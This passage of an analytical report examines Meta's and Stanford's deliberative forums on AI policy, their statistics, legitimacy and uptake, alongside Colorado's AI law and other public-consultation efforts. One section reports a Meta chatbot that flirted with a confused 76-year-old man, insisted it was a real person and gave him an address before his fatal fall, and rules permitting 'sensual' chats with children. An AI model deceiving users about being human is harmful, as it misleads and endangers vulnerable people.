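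Nobody can calculate a difference in differences from these reports. Some of the changes are large enough that the forum probably caused at least part of them. Americans who merely answered a questionnaire twice probably wouldn't have moved 18 points toward workplace and school rules. It is less certain that the forum caused the smaller changes, since the control group's opinions also shifted on some proposals in 2023.

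The published results are incomplete in other ways. Data sharing was on the agenda, but the American report covers it only in a table on urban and rural differences, which shows that rural participants were less willing to share data for financial help or personalized recommendations. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* announces a preference for culturally tailored wearables and broad support for agents that respond to emotional cues, but neither country report contains results on these subjects. Both findings closely resemble those of the October 2024 forum, so they may have been carried over by mistake.

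### American views of AI in 2023 and 2025

The American report also compares how participants at different forums saw AI's impact on their lives. Before deliberating, 49.8 percent of American participants thought it was positive in October 2023, and 38.2 percent did in November 2025. After deliberating, the figures were 54.4 and 47.2 percent. Stanford gives the fall between the two post-deliberation figures as 9.7 points, but it is 7.2. The same passage attributes the 2025 figure to the Industry-Wide Forum, but it comes from the glasses forum.

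The figures from before deliberation are a better guide to the public mood because they do not depend on what people learned at each forum. The Indian report compares the answers given after each forum and describes a small drop since 2024, from 83.1 to 82.3 percent. But the share of Indian participants who arrived with a positive view rose from 71.3 to 77.7 percent.

Sampling error alone cannot explain a fall of nearly 12 points among Americans, but these were different people at different events. The 2023 sample had an unusually large share of chatbot users. If the 2025 sample was closer to the public, the comparison exaggerates the change. Americans had probably become less positive about AI, but two forums are not enough to measure the change well. During the 2025 forum, American participants became 9 points more positive, about twice the rise in 2023, but again there is no control figure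 to subtract.

### Polls on public policy

A poll on government use of AI provides better evidence that learning about AI can make people more willing to accept it. In an article in *AI & SOCIETY*, whose abstract CDDRL reproduces, Arnesen, Broderstad, Fishkin, Johannesson and Siu describe a Deliberative Poll on using AI to help decide where to resettle refugees, how to move people from welfare into work and whom to release on parole. Overall, participants became more supportive of these uses after learning more about them.

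This appears to be the Norwegian experiment described earlier, whose two deliberating groups allow a fairer comparison than the Meta forums' control groups. But the researchers varied whether people deliberated about AI, not how much they knew, so the arguments in the briefing may have persuaded people independently of any facts they learned. The abstract doesn't mention a sponsor.

Gelauff and colleagues also list a March 2024 poll in Taiwan on using AI to protect the integrity of information. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs organized it with Stanford, so in this case a government was asking its own citizens about a policy problem it faced.

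The most specific of the policy polls covered the provisions of an act Colorado passed in 2024 to regulate algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, as opposed to generative AI such as chatbots. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the poll, held in October 2025 with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. The control groups had 273 and 67 members. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, the rights of consumers, and the legal duties of the companies that develop and use these systems. Stanford's summary does not give results or name a funder.

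The Colorado sample is too small to guide legislators on questions where opinion is closely divided. With 52 people, the margin of error on a result near 50 percent is about 14 points, and subtracting the change in a control group of 67 adds uncertainty. The national sample has a margin of about 7 points, which is small enough to detect strong majorities.

The law's future was uncertain when Stanford's participants discussed it. TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* reports that the law's sponsor, state senator Robert Rodriguez, tried to amend it in 2025 but gave up for lack of support. Two rival bills then failed in a special session, mainly over who should be liable for harm, and legislators postponed the law's start to June 2026. In the same month as the Stanford poll, Governor Jared Polis convened a working group that negotiated in private,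 often with business and technology groups on the same side.

The governor's group agreed on recommendations in March 2026. CAID, which tracks state AI legislation, describes them as a proposal to replace the law. Birkeland reported in *AI policy group makes recommendations on implementing state's first-of-its-kind 2024 artificial intelligence* (2026) that Rodriguez welcomed the group's work but wanted a law with strong enforcement. He most wanted consumers to have access to the decisions algorithms make about them and a chance to correct them. Stanford's participants had also discussed consumer rights, but in relation to an act the group was already planning to rewrite.

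## Whether company-sponsored deliberation legitimately informs AI policy

In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025) argued that a small group decides in private how AI systems may treat millions of users. In her view, competition, blind spots and haste lead even well-meaning companies to make mistakes, and a diverse group of informed users would raise questions that internal teams miss. She cited Meta's forums and the Industry-Wide Forum as promising examples, but added that "voluntary experiments aren't enough".

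Siu asks companies to make public input an essential part of product development. She asks policymakers for "institutional frameworks that incentivize deliberative democracy", but does not specify what these would be. A subsidy for holding forums would fit that description. A law requiring companies to answer the public's recommendations would fit it only loosely, but would do far more to stop them from ignoring the results.

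Siu's case combines a practical argument with a democratic one. The practical argument is that companies make better products when they know what informed users want. This only requires the poll to be accurate, and the company can weigh the results against cost and profit as it would any market research. CDDRL makes the democratic argument that people affected by a policy have a right to discuss it and to know the reasons for it, and that public input helps hold powerful AI companies accountable. This is a much higher standard, because a company that picks the questions and may ignore the answers is not accountable to the people it consulted.

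### Who chooses the questions

Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 chatbot forum. According to Democracy Technologies, Meta's generative AI and governance teams set the topics with Stanford. Canning Malkin, who researches agenda-setting in citizens' assemblies, told the site that even governments rarely approach deliberation neutrally, and that before anyone selects the participants, they limit what it can achieve.

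Meta looks for topics that are significant, difficult and broad enough to affect "an entire governance category, not just a single product". Results on broad topics stay useful for longer, but this criterion also steers forums away from the decisions that most directly affect users. For example, a question about one of Meta's own flirtatious characters would be too narrow, although a forum can ask about romance with chatbots in general.

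In Meta's defense, governments also choose the topics of most public deliberations. Stanford ran the 2023 poll and published detailed results, and outside advisers vetted the briefing. But these safeguards limit Meta's influence over the answers more than its influence over the questions, since a balanced briefing can still omit the proposal participants would have cared about most.

Other formats can be more flexible. In spring 2026, an assembly of residents in Snohomish County, Washington, met over three weekends to recommend how the county government should use AI. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that one member, Jessica Rhodes, complained that the facilitators dismissed environmental concerns as off topic. She and a few others wrote environmental proposals, and the facilitators eventually agreed to attach them to the final report. Participants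 in a Deliberative Poll can raise whatever they like in discussion, but the questionnaire records their opinions only on proposals the organizers wrote.

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab announced that Meta was also backing a consortium of independent researchers to evaluate the forum data, and that Meta's AI experts were working with the lab on ways to scale up deliberation. This doesn't show that anyone changed a result, but a lab that hopes to run the next forum has a reason not to embarrass its sponsor. Evaluators with no ties to Meta or the lab would be more convincing, especially on findings such as the rise in positive views of AI, which Stanford and Meta publicized without control data.

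The lab's links with industry go beyond the polls. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* announced an invitation-only symposium for July 27, 2026, where industry leaders and experts would discuss trust, AI literacy and the obstacles to adopting AI. It promised open reports and industry-wide recommendations. Closed meetings are normal in academia, and this one would not set any company's rules. But its theme treats low adoption as a problem to solve, when people who have thought carefully about AI may sensibly decide not to use it.

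### Whom the participants represent

Meta writes that the forums let it learn from the people who use its products, and also that they need a true cross-section of communities. These groups differ because people who use none of Meta's products may still have a stake in them, such as bystanders filmed by AI glasses or the family of someone who becomes attached to a chatbot. Children can use Meta's chatbots from the age of 13, but the 2023 forum consulted adults.

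Those adults volunteered, so they were probably also keener on AI than most people. Meta AI reaches about a billion people a month, according to *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an August 2026 essay by Hélène Landemore, a Yale political theorist who advocates citizens' assemblies on technology. A forum's participants can't consent to anything on behalf of those users, who didn't choose them and can't remove them.

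Participants in a company-sponsored deliberation don't need to be representative of the public if their job is only to advise. Siu compares them with the small teams that write the rules now, and even a skewed sample has a much wider range of experience than those teams. Landemore defends imperfect consultation by noting that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them instead of throwing them out. This is a good reason to start consulting the public, but it depends on someone being able to make the corrections. Women eventually won the vote and could change the law, while nobody outside Meta can make the company widen its next sample.

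Landemore wants Meta to replace its "one-off pilots" with a standing global institution on the scale of Meta AI's audience. A larger forum would reduce chance errors and bring in more countries, but it would still overrepresent people who like discussing AI, because they are more likely to volunteer. Average opinion is also a poor guide to protecting unusually vulnerable users. Most people may be happy with humanlike chatbots even if a few come to serious harm from them.

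### What Meta owes the participants

Meta made no commitment before the 2023 forum about what it would do with the results. Democracy Technologies found some participants confused about why Meta was consulting them and what would happen next. Governments that hold deliberations often promise at least to consider the recommendations, and the public can pressure them if they don't. Kris Rose, Meta's head of governance insights, called this "a fair question" and said it was understandable that people wanted to see real commitment.

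Aviv Ovadya, an advocate of deliberative governance who had seen Meta's process from the inside, called it a valuable proof of concept in a 2023 Wired article that The Living Library excerpted. Ovadya wrote that to be truly democratic, the process would have to be more public and give participants more power. According to the Behavioural Insights Team, participants urged tech companies to keep holding deliberations and to promote transparency.

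The human rights lawyer Jonathan van Geuns makes a harsher criticism in *Beyond the Façade* (2025). Van Geuns does not mention the Stanford forums but attacks "participation-washing", in which companies and governments invite criticism, keep full control of the outcome and then present the consultation as evidence that they are acting. Van Geuns would judge participation by whether it shifts decision-making authority and leads to material changes, and wants public oversight boards that can legally veto uses of AI.

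Meta's forums don't give participants any authority over its decisions, and Meta never said they would. That alone doesn't justify giving participants a veto. People who meet for one weekend aren't accountable for the consequences, and some of their answers conflict, so somebody has to interpret them. A more modest demand is that the sponsor commit in advance to explaining publicly what it will change and why it won't change the rest. Democracy Technologies suggested that Meta agree to a specific response before future forums. According to The Daily Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots*, Snohomish County planned a similar reply, in which the county council would explain which proposals it would adopt, which it wouldn't, and why.

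The forums have no binding element, though Meta has bound itself before by pledging to carry out its Oversight Board's decisions on individual cases unless doing so would break the law. It also funds the board through an irrevocable trust. The board's recommendations are not binding, however, and Meta did not act on one to suspend the account of Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia.

### Changes that Meta attributes to the forums

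The most specific example of a sponsor acting on the results comes from the December 2022 forum on the metaverse. Meta says the forum had "a direct role" in adding mute assist, a form of automatic speech detection, to the tools for people who build public worlds on its Horizon platform.

The claims about the chatbot forum are vaguer. Meta writes in *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* that the results guided transparency features such as user notifications, informed its approach to chatbot memory, and helped a team decide that AI agents should start with a more neutral user experience by default. Meta does not date these decisions or describe what it would have done without the forum. It would probably have given chatbots a memory anyway, because memory makes them more useful, though the forum may have influenced the controls. Meta's account doesn't mention that the version of memory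 participants liked best let users delete their history.

For the later forums, Meta reports findings but no resulting changes. When the results of the October 2024 forum came out, Stanford announced that Meta would disclose more about how it used them. Meta updated its page on that forum in March 2026, 17 months after the event, but named no product or policy change. Meta says only that it hopes the Industry-Wide Forum can serve as a "blueprint" for further discussion, and neither Meta nor Stanford attributes any change at the other five companies to that forum. Stanford also promised calls with participants from every forum since 2022 to explain the findings and Meta's response. Such calls are good practice, but they don't help the rest of the public judge what Meta did.

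### Meta's internal chatbot rules

Siu opened her article with an episode from August 2025, when Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined acceptable behavior for the company's chatbots. The staff who approved it included legal, public policy and engineering employees and Meta's chief ethicist, according to Global News' reprint of the Reuters story, *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*. The rules allowed chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called those passages erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

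Adults at the 2023 forum were asked about users in general, so their answers can't show what they thought of the rules on children. Their answers are easier to compare with the rules on adults. Horwitz (2025) found in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* that Meta had kept provisions allowing romantic roleplay with adults. Meta's rules also didn't restrict chatbots from telling users they were real people or proposing to meet them.

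Horwitz reported on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man who had suffered a stroke and had bouts of confusion. A Meta chatbot called Big sis Billie flirted with him, repeatedly told him it was real and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he fell while rushing to catch a train there and died three days later.

The forum's results on romance mostly went against Meta's rule. Large majorities in every country preferred to limit chatbots to friendly companionship, though many Brazilians also supported any legal use.

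The conflict over honesty is sharper. Most participants in every country opposed making chatbots as humanlike as possible without telling users. Meta could reply that it did tell users, since the chat began with a notice that AI generates the messages, and "AI" appeared under the character's name. Most participants also did not want a reminder with every reply. But Billie's first few messages pushed the notice off the screen, and when Wongbandue asked whether the chatbot was real, it said yes, which contradicted the notice and left it of little use.

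The forum's condition that users must know they are talking to AI did not specify what counts as telling them. New York's legislators were more precise; Horwitz reports that the state requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours.

The comparison is also limited because neither news report establishes when Meta wrote each rule, so some may predate the forum. The rules also set out what chatbots were allowed to do, which may differ from what they usually did. But four months after Wongbandue's death, and more than a year after Meta published the forum's results, a Reuters reporter found that Meta's characters still proposed romance and insisted they were real. Two people told Horwitz that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had scolded managers in 2024 for moving too cautiously on digital companions. Meta had no comment on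 this.

Siu treats the episode as a reason for more public deliberation. But Meta had already asked the public about chatbots that pass for human, and had received a clear answer. Another forum would not have helped much unless Meta had been obliged to check its rules against the results. The episode therefore supports her remark about voluntary experiments more than her hope that deliberation will improve companies' rules. Publishing the results did at least let outsiders compare the rules with them, which private market research would not have done.

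### Other ways to consult the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles for an AI model from about 1,000 Americans. Landemore reports that Anthropic tested a model based on them and found it less biased in some areas than its standard model. The public's influence was more direct here than in anything Meta has reported, because the public's principles went into a working model. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, with input from outside experts and Claude but not from the public.

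The Collective Intelligence Project also runs Global Dialogues, which ask people in many countries about AI. The sixth round covered AI agents and had more than a thousand participants. The project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten preferred agents that ask permission before acting in high-stakes settings, even if this makes them slower. The Industry-Wide Forum reached a similar conclusion, but the two results are not independent, because the project developed this round with the forum's organizers and shared its findings with them.

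The Snohomish assembly gave its members more control over the result. Organizers sent letters to thousands of residents, chose a demographically representative group from those who replied, and paid each member $500. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* reports 40 people at the start and KNKX reports 29, so some may have dropped out. Members wrote their own recommendations, each of which needed 80 percent of the vote, and passed 35, including one that county staff disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails. A proposal to use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace entire departments, got 79 percent, which was one vote short if all 29 members voted.

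In Snohomish, the county executive kept staff away from the assembly to protect it from influence, so members could not question the people for whom they were writing policy. Company-sponsored forums could do better on this point because the sponsor's engineers can explain what is feasible.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, propose a global assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which hunters do best by cooperating but settle for a hare if they doubt the others will stay. Companies and countries might slow down together if each could trust the others to do so. Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators engaged by the companies can't create this trust, and that it requires a witness all the rivals find credible. Such an assembly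 would be much more independent than the Stanford forums, but someone would still have to pay for it and choose its questions. In August, Landemore had suggested that AI companies start a global consultation themselves because no government can reach as many people.

If AI agents deliberated for them, people might not have to attend. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had agents interview people and then argue on their behalf about how to divide an AI safety budget. The 746 American participants also joined a discussion with four AI agents themselves, and separately gave their views to a single AI that wrote the policy. Their average satisfaction out of 10 was 7.6 when they joined the discussion, 6.9 when an agent represented them and 6.1 when the single AI wrote the policy. They rated the first two methods about equally fair.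 None of the three involved talking to other people, so the experiment can't show how agents compare with a Deliberative Poll.

In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, agents told to write longer messages or cooperate less had more influence. People who are good at instructing agents could therefore dominate, as confident speakers can in face-to-face discussions. Anthis and colleagues also suggest using agents for decisions that depend on confidential company or government information. This would add to the secrecy Siu objects to, because people could not fully check what their agent had learned or conceded.

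Replacing human participants entirely with AI agents looks much less promising. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes agents built from the survey records of participants in a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on nuclear reactors. The agents reproduced neither the real panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions changed.

| | Who sets the agenda | Selection | Discussion | Uptake |
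|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's forums with Stanford | Meta and Stanford | National samples of volunteers | Small online groups, expert panels | Meta decides, and credits two forums with changes |
| Public constitution, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | About 1,000 Americans | Written principles and votes | One test model |
| Global Dialogues, sixth round | Collective Intelligence Project, with the Industry-Wide Forum | Over 1,000 people in several regions | Survey questions | Findings went to the Industry-Wide Forum |
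| Snohomish County, 2026 | County and nonprofit organizers | Random letters, then demographic balancing | Three weekends in person | Council to reply with reasons |
| Landemore and Tang's assembly | Independent of companies and governments | Representative of humanity's diversity | Citizens' assembly | Proposal only |
| AI agents, 2026 | Researchers | 746 Americans from an online panel | Agents speak for people | Experiment only |

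Of these efforts, only the Snohomish assembly reported to an elected body that had agreed to consider its recommendations. But a county council mainly controls its own use of AI and has little control over the chatbots its residents use at home. Requiring companies such as Meta to reply publicly with reasons would probably take a state or national law. Such a law is one specific way policymakers could act on Siu's request.
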